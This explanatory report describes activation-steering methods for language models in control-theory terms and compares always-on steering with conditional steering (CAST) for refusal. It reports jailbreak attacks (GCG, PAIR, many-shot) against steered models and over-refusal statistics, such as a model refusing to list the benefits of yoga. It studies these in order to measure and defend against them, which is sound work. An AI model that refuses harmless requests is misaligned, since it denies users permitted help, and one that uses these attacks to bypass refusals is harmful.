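# Open-loop and closed-loop activation steering for conditional control of language models

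## Background: steering a model's activations, and what control theory calls a loop

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the intermediate results it computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. The model's weights, which are fixed after training, stay the same. Researchers have used steering to reduce toxic language, turn a model's refusals on and off, and pull its writing toward a chosen topic. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and takes few resources to apply.

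The simplest version of activation steering applies the same push to everything the model processes, and a constant push toward refusal makes the model refuse harmless prompts too. Many newer methods therefore take a measurement first and use it to determine whether to push or how hard. Their designers often describe them in terms from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, and two of these terms, "conditional" and "closed-loop", are easy to confuse. A method that inspects a prompt and acts on the result, but never checks whether the action worked, is conditional but not closed-loop.

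### How a transformer builds its activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the standard design, each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates that vector step by step. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update for the token at position $i$ in layer $l$ as two additions (with $h$ here for the vector):

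$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention step brings in information from the tokens up to and including position $i$. The MLP, a small neural network, works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector, so what an early layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation.

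After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs through all its layers again. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes this as three separate clocks, which tick with each layer, each generated token and each training step. Each tick of the generation clock contains a complete run through the layers, of which there are between 6 and about 100. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a control loop in its own right, but that loop operates during training, while steering happens with the weights frozen. A steering correction can therefore have effects along two axes, the layer axis and the token axis.

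Suppose someone alters only the activations entering layer 15. For the current token, the change affects layer 15 and every layer above it. Through attention, it also affects later tokens in those layers. But the next token's activation entering layer 15 depends only on the words in the context and on layers 1 to 14, which the change never reached. The change can therefore affect later activations entering layer 15 only by altering a word that the model writes.

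### Making a steering vector

Steering relies on the observation that models seem to represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving an activation along the right direction strengthens or weakens the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a steering vector as a direction that shifts the model's output toward a target behaviour when scaled and added to an activation. The same review notes that steering can also test cause and effect. If moving activations along a direction reliably changes a behaviour, the direction probably helps produce it.

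The commonest recipe is difference-in-means. Arditi and colleagues collected 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, ran a chat model on each, and recorded activations at the template tokens that come just after the instruction, where the model is about to answer. They then averaged each group and subtracted:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(t)$$

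Features the two groups share, such as being instructions in English, roughly cancel. The procedure yields one candidate vector for every combination of layer and token position. The team tried each candidate on held-out prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while changing little else.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) briefly describes the main alternative recipes. Activation Addition (ActAdd) needs a single pair of contrasting prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. Representation Engineering takes the difference vectors from many pairs and uses principal component analysis to extract their main axis of variation. A vector from one pair can work surprisingly well. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), which introduces ActAdd, the pair is the words "Love"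 and "Hate", and a model steered with their difference continues "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The contrast can also be one that no single word expresses. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's attempts at mathematics problems, took the average over those that reached a verified answer within a token limit, and subtracted the average over all the others.

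Subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's keeps every difference between the groups, including unwanted ones. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) therefore describes difference-in-means vectors as entangled, because one direction carries several concepts and steering along it changes them all. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares refusals from 11 sets of prompts and finds that their directions differ, although removing a direction built from all 11 sets still suppresses refusal broadly. So "the refusal direction" is best read as shorthand for a large component that different kinds of refusal share.

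### Addition and ablation

Write $h$ for an activation and $v$ for a steering vector scaled to length one. Addition moves the activation a fixed distance along the vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Directional ablation instead removes whatever part of the activation lies along the vector:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

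The number $v^\top h$ is the projection of the activation onto the vector. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) call it the feature strength in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. Most steering controllers are designed to measure this quantity.

An example with activations of two numbers instead of thousands shows how addition and ablation differ. Let $v = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 2$. Addition moves every activation two units to the right, so $(3, 4)$ becomes $(5, 4)$ and $(-1, 4)$ becomes $(1, 4)$. Ablation turns both into $(0, 4)$, moving the first by three units to the left and the second by one unit to the right, so the size and sign of the push depend on the activation.

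Ablation is a special case of moving the feature strength to a target $\beta^*$. Skifstad and colleagues prove that the smallest push that does this is $(\beta^* - v^\top h)\,v$, which becomes ablation when $\beta^* = 0$. The choice of zero is a convention, and the recipe for $v$ does not guarantee that harmless prompts have an average feature strength of zero.

The two operations also differ in where people apply them. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at every token, but only at the layer it came from. They ablate at every token and every layer, after both the attention step and the MLP. Conventions for $\alpha$ also vary, so strengths from different papers are not directly comparable. Some researchers keep the raw difference of means, whose length carries information, while others rescale it to length one. Lu and colleagues multiply their push by the length of the current activation.

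### Refusal, over-refusal and the usual measures

Developers fine-tune chat models to carry out ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. For example, with the refusal vector added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, giving the reason that yoga can be dangerous. Researchers often detect refusals by searching the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This takes little computation but doesn't check whether the rest of the answer is coherent or harmful, so Arditi and colleagues also used a second model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to label each answer safe or unsafe.

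Checking the target behaviour alone would miss the damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists side effects that earlier work had found, among them less coherent text, a trade-off between the wanted behaviour and general capability, and results that swing from one prompt to the next. These measures come up repeatedly:

- Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a score of 16 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower usually means more fluent.
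- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) measures general knowledge and reasoning by the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- RealToxicityPrompts measures how toxic a model's continuations are when it completes sentence openings taken from the web. An automatic classifier, often Google's Perspective API, does the scoring.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports that the unsteered Llama 3 model scored 0.127 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and that its continuations had a perplexity of 16.0.

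### A heated house

A house with central heating illustrates the terms control theory uses for acting on a system and checking the result. The *plant* is the system being controlled, here the house and its furnace. Its *state* is everything you would need to know now to predict what happens next, including the temperatures of the air, walls and radiators. The *measured signal* is only one part of the state, the air temperature at the thermostat. The *setpoint* is the target temperature on the dial, and the *error* is the setpoint minus the measured signal. A *disturbance* is anything other than the controller's command that changes the temperature, such as a cold night or an open window.

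Three devices could control the furnace. A timer switches it on at six and off at eight, whatever the weather. A weather compensator uses a sensor on the outside wall to send hotter water to the radiators on colder days. A room thermostat compares the indoor temperature with the temperature set on its dial. The UK government's *Improving Boiler Standards and Efficiency Consultation* makes much the same distinction between weather compensators, which respond to external temperatures, and load compensators, which respond to internal ones.

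The timer is *open loop*. It works if somebody chose the right hours beforehand and conditions stay as expected. The weather compensator uses *feedforward*. It measures a disturbance, the outdoor temperature, and compensates before the cold reaches the living room, which a thermostat cannot do. But the furnace does not affect the outdoor temperature. If someone leaves a window open, the compensator keeps sending water at the temperature suited to the weather, and the room gets cold. The thermostat is *closed loop*, or *feedback*. Heat from the furnace warms the room, which changes the reading, and the new reading turns the furnace off. An open window also changes the reading, so the thermostat can respond even though no one planned for it.

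Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of an engineering textbook, calls a system open loop if the controller does not use a measurement of the output it is controlling. By that definition, the weather compensator and the timer are both open loop. Weather compensation also works well with a room sensor, and the British consultation proposed requiring new gas boilers to come with controls that combine the two.

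*Gain* is how strongly a controller responds to a given error. Take a furnace whose output is proportional to the error, at $K$ kilowatts per degree, in a house that each kilowatt keeps two degrees warmer than outdoors. With 5° outside and the dial at 20°, the temperature $T$ settles where

$$T = 5 + 2K(20 - T), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad 20 - T = \frac{15}{1 + 2K}$$

The house settles at 15° with $K = 1$, five degrees short of the target, and at 19° with $K = 7$. It never reaches 20° because the furnace would be off at zero error. Engineers call the remaining gap the steady-state error. A common fix is to add an integral term, which accumulates past errors and keeps adjusting the furnace's output until the error is zero. A derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, can damp the response. A controller with all three terms is a PID controller.

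Raising the gain shrinks the error, and in this static calculation the gain can be raised without limit. Real systems respond with a delay, so a high gain can make them unstable. In Pearson's example, a public-address system's amplifier is turned up too far, and sound from the speakers enters the microphone and comes out louder until the system squeals. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary on another control textbook's companion site, lists two drawbacks of feedback: it can cause instability, and it feeds noise from an imperfect sensor into the system. An open-loop controller cannot make a stable plant unstable through feedback.

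### The same words for a language model

The terms carry over to steering as follows.

| Term | Heated house | Steered language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | House and furnace | The model's layers; on the token axis, also the sampler that picks each token |
| State | Temperatures of air, walls and radiators | Activations at the current layer; on the token axis, the whole text so far |
| Measured signal | Air temperature at the thermostat | Usually the feature strength, $v^\top h$ |
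| Setpoint | Number on the dial | Target feature strength, $\beta^*$ |
| Error | Dial minus reading | $\beta^* - v^\top h$ |
| Disturbance | Cold night, open window | Wording of the prompt, chance in sampling |
| Gain | Kilowatts per degree | Size of the push per unit of error |

Steering methods differ in what they treat as a time step. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat each layer as a step, so their integral term accumulates errors from the layers below. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, treat each generated token as a step. They compute an error at every token and steer more often when the text has been falling behind the setpoint.

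The layer axis and the token axis present a controller with rather different conditions. The layer axis has only a few dozen steps, and each layer has its own weights, so the plant changes at every step. Farid notes that ideas about long-run behaviour need finite-time replacements there because the run is so short. On the token axis, an answer can run to thousands of steps, but the sampler makes a random draw at each one, and the state grows with the text.

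The measured signal is the row that needs the most care, because feature strength stands in for a behaviour that the controller cannot measure directly. A thermostat near a fireplace has the same weakness, since it can keep the living room at the right temperature while someone freezes in the study. Steering also changes the measurement directly. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation raises the feature strength by exactly $\alpha$, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

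### A test for a closed loop

A steering method is closed loop if the controller's measurement depends on its own earlier actions. It is feedforward if the controller measures something its actions cannot affect, and open loop in the plainest sense if the controller measures nothing. A method's classification can differ between the layer axis and the token axis.

Activation addition is open loop because it doesn't measure anything to decide how to steer. The vector and its strength $\alpha$ are fixed before the prompt arrives, and the same vector is added to every activation. The effect on the output still varies, since later layers process each altered activation in its own context, but that effect isn't used to adjust $\alpha$. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, likewise describes a constant intervention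 on activations as open loop.

Nguyen and colleagues disagree. They treat addition as a proportional controller whose error is the steering vector, because the vector is the gap between the average activations and the desired ones. But the averages come from training prompts, so a user's prompt gets the same push however far its own activations are from the target. Skifstad and colleagues object on similar grounds to the more elaborate PID method that Nguyen's team builds on this idea, calling it effectively open loop because its control signals are computed offline. They are right by the test used here, since signals computed in advance don't respond to the user's prompt, just as a timer whose hours were set by running a thermostat in a similar house doesn't respond to the temperature in this one.

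Ablation measures the feature strength $v^\top h$ and adds $-(v^\top h)\,v$ to the activation, as a proportional controller with a setpoint of zero and a gain of one would. Whether it closes a loop depends on how many layers it acts on. Suppose three successive layers each write 2 units along $v$. Without ablation, the feature strength after each layer would be 2, then 4, then 6. With ablation after every layer, the measurements are 2, 2 and 2, because each ablation removes what the next measurement would otherwise have included. Later measurements depend on the controller's earlier actions, so this is proportional feedback along the layer axis. With ablation at only one layer, that loop disappears, and the controller's action can affect later measurements only through the words the model writes.

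Ablation at every layer is still feedback, even though Arditi and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a one-time edit of the weights, after which no part of the model writes along $v$ and nothing is measured. Any proportional rule with a fixed gain can be absorbed into its plant in this way. If a system follows $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$ and the controller sets $u_k = -Kx_k$, the result is $x_{k+1} = (A - BK)x_k$, which looks like a slightly different system with no controller. Ablation is about as simple as feedback gets, with one fixed gain and no memory of past errors.

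Ablation also shows that a method can be closed loop without selecting which prompts to steer, since it runs on every prompt, harmful or harmless. The reverse combination is common. For example, a method may check the user's prompt for signs of a harmful request before any steering, then apply a fixed push if it finds them. This method is conditional because its action depends on the check, but it is open loop because the push cannot change the prompt that was checked. Similarly, the weather compensator may distinguish cold days from mild ones very well, but it cannot detect that the room is still cold.

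Gates that make a new decision at every generated token are harder to classify as open-loop or closed-loop. Eshraghi and colleagues describe one that steers whenever the current token's feature strength falls below a threshold, and they call it memoryless. They reserve "closed-loop" for a second gate, which also keeps a running average of recent errors. By the test, though, both are closed along the token axis, because steering one token can change the words that follow and so change the next reading. A loop can be closed without memory, as in a simple thermostat, which keeps no record of past temperatures. How tightly the loop is closed depends on how much a push at one token changes the feature strength at the next.

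## Always-on steering: what a constant push does

Always-on steering applies the same push to every prompt, whether the user wants a cake recipe or instructions for making a bomb. It is still the best method for some tasks.

### One push for three prompts

Suppose a developer wants a feature strength of 2 for three prompts whose strengths are −2, 0 and 1.5. The developer has tuned the push on the prompt at −2, which needs a push of 4.

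| Feature strength before steering | After a constant push of 4 | Push that would reach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The prompt that started furthest from the target lands on it, but the one that started closest gets eight times the push it needed and ends up 3.5 units too high. No other constant would put all three on the target, because adding a constant moves every prompt the same distance and leaves them as spread out as before. The constant with the smallest total squared error is the average of the three matched pushes, about 2.17. It leaves the lowest prompt 1.83 short of the target and the highest 1.67 above it.

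Overshooting matters because extra steering does harm. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models as they summarised chat dialogues, news stories and scientific papers. Each steering vector was the raw difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the full distance from the negative average to the positive one. At strengths above 2, the summaries got substantially worse in every model. They began to include made-up facts that suited the tone, such as happy events missing from the article, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with the steering direction. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

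### Dose and response

A constant push can also have very different effects on behaviour, depending on where a prompt starts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this with a probability $p$ that the model's answer will fit some concept, such as a narcissistic persona. They assume that the model represents the concept along a direction $d$, and that a simple classifier can read it from the amount $\beta$ of $d$ in an activation. The log-odds of the concept, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are then $a\beta + b$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. Adding $m$ copies of $d$ raises $\beta$ by $m$, so

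$$\log\frac{p_{\text{steered}}}{1-p_{\text{steered}}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + a\,m$$

The shift in log-odds is the same for every input, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. This is because probability follows log-odds along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A push of 4 log-odds units raises a probability of 0.2% to 12%, one of 12% to 88%, and one of 88% to 99.8%. The same coefficient is therefore too weak for the first prompt and stronger than necessary for the last. On the flat upper part of the curve, extra strength hardly changes the behaviour but keeps moving the activation away from its normal values.

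Bigelow and colleagues tested the account mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personas such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They varied the steering strength and also the number $N$ of example answers in the prompt, from 0 to 128, all of them in character. Their full equation has four fitted constants:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

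(Here $\alpha$ is a constant that makes each further example count for less, not a steering strength.) Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The sigmoid held only up to strengths of about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. Far beyond those strengths, the probability of an in-character answer drifted back towards 50%, which is chance on a yes-or-no question.

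Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages over 100 prompts at a time. The equation implies that individual prompts respond as described above, but they did not check this. If prompts start from different log-odds, the average of their curves is flatter than each curve alone, so a single prompt may switch more abruptly than the published curves show.

In the same equation, a constant push against a persona makes $m$ negative, which raises the number of examples needed to bring the persona out. But as a long conversation adds examples to the prompt, the term in $N$ keeps growing while the push stays the same, so enough examples will outweigh any fixed push. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour, can therefore overcome a constant push.

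### Finding a push that works

Some concepts are much harder to steer than others. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful single direction often exists for these harder concepts but takes a lot of searching to find, whereas researchers have often concluded that no single direction captures them. ("Rank-1" means steering with one direction.) They studied 20 concepts, from apathy to a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. In each trial of their search, they steered at one layer and one strength, generated answers, and had another language model judge them to produce a score out of 100.

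Searching all layers took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best score found in the run. Limiting the search to the 15 layers where the difference vectors from separate prompts were most similar cut the average to 8.2 trials and hardly changed the best score. However, the narrower search noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. Still, for a typical concept, a developer can find a good constant push in about a dozen trials and does not have to repeat the search for each user.

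Concepts whose direction changes with the input pose a harder problem. Robertson and colleagues measure this variation with a quantity they call granularity. They ask each of 100 questions under five pairs of contrasting prompts and compute a difference vector for each pair. Granularity is the average similarity between vectors from the same question, divided by the average similarity between all the vectors. A value near 1 means one direction serves every question about equally well. A high value means the direction changes from question to question, so the average direction is a compromise.

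Concepts with higher granularity took more trials to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and reached lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46). These moderate correlations each account for only about a fifth of the variation, but they point to a problem absent from the three-prompt example, where all three prompts needed a push in the same direction. When the right direction varies between prompts, adjusting the strength for each prompt won't fully correct the error.

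### What else the push changes

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about side effects in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. The team trained one on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and looked for features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They clamped one of these features, holding it at a fixed value on every prompt. This is equivalent to adding a fixed vector wherever the feature would have been zero.

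The table gives their results in percent. The refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a test set that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. For the last row, the team steered only on prompts that a separate classifier labelled unsafe.

| Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
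|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Always on, clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Always on, clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Clamped to 12 if flagged unsafe | 85.9 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 84.7 |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain the lost accuracy. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU its answers were heavily biased toward option C. Clamping a feature unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, could lower the scores even further, and it led the model to write that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

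Lower clamps did less damage, but how well they worked depended on the attack. Clamping two refusal features to 4 cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends a computer-generated string to the prompt, from 54% to 13%, and lowered the MMLU score by only three points. However, the team had generated those strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who knew about the steering might do better. Against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, clamping one feature to 4 lowered the success rate only from 91% to 87%, and it took a clamp of 12 to bring the rate down to 10%.

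Later work suggests that part of this loss of capability came from the technique. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* that ordinary steering vectors preserve capability better than sparse features when the aim is to add refusal. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier sparse-feature methods on harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, and found that some were too weak and others looked safe only because the model's output had become incoherent. The paper's own method adds a fixed set of refusal features at the start of the answer and switches off features that support the harmful reply. It largely preserves general capability, but it is not a purely constant push, because it chooses which features to switch off for each prompt.

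A developer who checks only general capability can miss other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited vectors for the character traits sycophancy and hallucination in three models. Most of their results concern preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning on examples of the unwanted trait and removes it afterwards. The vector already supplies the trait during training, so fine-tuning should build less of it into the weights.

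As the strength of the hallucination vector rose from 0 to 3, attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5 14B. Within each series of strengths, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points. The hallucination trait weakened much less than attack success and stayed at 70% or more. The models became safer, but this may be partly because fine-tuning on the hallucination examples had eroded refusal and the vector prevented some of that erosion.

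The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts from another test, XSTest, fell. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, but the model improved on a third safety test. Each figure comes from a single run without a confidence interval, so the smaller differences may be noise.

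The audit's other condition corresponds to always-on steering in this report's sense. Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from the original models while the models generated text. This brought both traits below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they steered Llama against hallucination at full strength, which dropped it to 40%. They did not measure refusal or MMLU in this condition, so the large shifts in refusal are evidence about steering during training. Those shifts do show that a steady MMLU score doesn't guarantee unchanged refusals, which also applies to always-on steering.

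### The case for a constant push

The best argument for always-on steering is that it doesn't rely on a classifier, which can miss harmful prompts. In the experiment on Phi-3 Mini, steering every prompt raised refusals of harmful requests by 37.7 percentage points, while steering only the flagged prompts raised them by 27.6. Steering only flagged prompts lost about a quarter of the benefit because the classifier missed some unsafe ones. Always-on steering also prevents an attacker from switching the steering off by fooling the classifier.

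A constant push also has fewer settings. A gated method such as CAST, which steers only prompts that resemble a chosen kind, needs a condition vector and a threshold on top of the usual layer and strength. Adding the same vector to every activation at a layer is equivalent to changing a bias, one of the constants stored in the model's weights, so a developer can build it into the model and add no computation at run time. The side effects are also easier to predict, because a test on ordinary prompts measures them directly. With a gated method, they also depend on how often it steers a prompt by mistake, and that rate may differ for real users.

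Developers can also limit the strength in advance by capping how far steering may move the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. *SteeringSafety* (2025) discards any combination of layer and strength whose average divergence on a set of general instructions exceeds 0.1, and reports that removing this cap often more than doubles entanglement. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), which aims at shorter written reasoning, derives a limit from a formula instead. For a steering strength $\gamma$, its bound is equivalent to

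$$\mathrm{KL} \le \tfrac14\left(a\gamma + \tfrac12 L\gamma^2\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is how far one unit of steering moves the scores that the model converts into token probabilities, and $L$ limits how much that response can curve. If the response is linear, $L$ is zero, and keeping the divergence below $\varepsilon$ requires $\gamma \le 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/a$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit on $\gamma$ is about $0.63/a$.

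A cap makes a constant push safer, but the push still isn't adjusted to each prompt. A few prompts can change a great deal even when the average change over general instructions is small, and the cap also limits the push on prompts that need the strongest one. Divergence also accumulates over an answer, so at 0.1 per token, a 200-token answer can reach a total of 20.

Whether these advantages outweigh the drawbacks depends mostly on how often the developer wants the behaviour. Always-on steering is poorly suited to refusal because most requests are harmless. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful and the Wild Guard rates for a clamp of 12 apply, always-on steering would produce about 38 more correct refusals and about 6,170 more mistaken ones per 10,000 prompts. Ordinary requests look less suspicious than those in Wild Guard, so there would probably be fewer mistakes in practice, but the number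 would have to fall by a factor of more than 100 to match the additional correct refusals.

Always-on steering makes sense for a trait that belongs in every answer, such as plain language or a cheerful tone, because there are no prompts to exempt. A gate that skips some of the text can weaken the trait. When Braun and colleagues switched steering off at tokens where the activation was already past the average positive example, text quality dropped less but control was weaker. They got a better balance between the two by steering constantly and also asking for the trait in the prompt. With the prompt added, Gemma 3 12B's sentiment changed about as much at a steering strength of 0.5 as it did at 1.5 with steering alone.

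## Switching steering on for chosen prompts

Most requests are harmless, so a developer who wants more refusals needs steering that switches on only for harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues used a separate classifier to detect them. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which uses the steered model's own activations instead and so needs no second model. CAST uses a condition vector to detect a kind of prompt and a behaviour vector, which is an ordinary steering vector, to change the response.

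### Two vectors and a threshold

CAST's rule for an activation $h$ is

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the behaviour vector, $\alpha$ is the strength, $c$ is the condition vector, and $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$. The function $f$ returns 1 if the similarity is on the required side of a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so a prompt is steered at full strength or not at all, whereas some other methods vary the strength. The formula is slightly misleading because it uses the same $h$ throughout, while CAST measures the similarity at one layer and adds $\alpha v$ at others.

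To make the behaviour vector for refusal, Lee and colleagues took 100 everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They attached 100 pairs of reply openings to each instruction, one refusing ("Sorry I can't") and one complying ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They then averaged the activations over only the words of the openings. For the condition vector, they paired each of 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged these activations over every token, because the two prompts differ throughout.

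At each layer, the team subtracted the mean of all the examples and took the first principal component, the main axis of variation. This axis separates the two groups well only if the difference between them outweighs the variation within them. Lee's code library, *activation_steering*, received a fix to this centring step in July 2025. A month later it switched to a pairwise version, which brings its results closer to the published ones. Tests of CAST that used an older version of the library may therefore have had poorer vectors.

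The similarity in the formula is easier to interpret in a simpler form. The projection of $h$ points either along $c$ or directly away from it, depending on which side $h$ lies, so its cosine similarity with $h$ is never negative:

$$\mathrm{sim}(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h) = \frac{|c^\top h|}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

This is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the activation and the condition vector. (The implementation also applies the function tanh to each entry of the projection, which leaves small entries almost unchanged.)

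Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a harmful activation can score lower than a harmless one. Suppose $c = (1, 0)$ points from harmless to harmful, a typical harmless activation is $(-3, 40)$ and a typical harmful one is $(-1, 40)$. The harmful activation lies further along $c$, but its similarity is only 0.025, against 0.075 for the harmless one. CAST would then have to steer when the similarity falls below the threshold. Lee and colleagues needed to steer below the threshold in three of the seven models in their main experiment and above it in the other four. They attribute the variation to differences in how layers represent the condition.

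A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison. It tries every combination in the first half of the model's layers and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of harmful prompts the gate flags, $FP$ the number of harmless prompts it flags, and $FN$ the number of harmful prompts it misses. A perfect gate scores 1. For Hermes 2 Pro, Nous Research's fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the search returned layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. Useful thresholds for this model lay between 0 and 0.1, while those for detecting harm in another model, Zephyr Beta, lay between 0.4 and 0.6. Each model therefore needs its own search, and a threshold that suits one set of prompts may not suit another.

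If a prompt meets the condition, CAST adds the behaviour vector at later layers that the developer chooses by hand. For Hermes 2 Pro, Lee and colleagues chose layer 15 and layers 17 to 24, with a separate vector for each layer and a strength of 1.7. According to IBM's reference page, CAST by default adds the vector both while the model processes the prompt and at every token it then generates.

Prompts that should not trigger steering can score very close to the threshold. *CAST*, a demonstration notebook by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, sets up Hermes 2 Pro to refuse legal questions, with steering switched on for scores below 0.038. Four legal prompts scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and four ordinary ones scored between 0.039 and 0.042, so the gate sorted all eight correctly. But a request for a short story about a dog scored only 0.0014 above the threshold. The F1 score from the search was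 0.829, or about 41 errors for every 100 correct detections, so the gate is less accurate than the eight examples suggest.

### Results on seven models

The main test used 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 450 harmful ones from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. Lee and colleagues ran each of seven models without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with CAST. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

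| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always on | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
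| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

Always-on steering made most of these models refuse nearly everything, which left them close to useless. CAST kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts but barely increased refusals of harmless ones. With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

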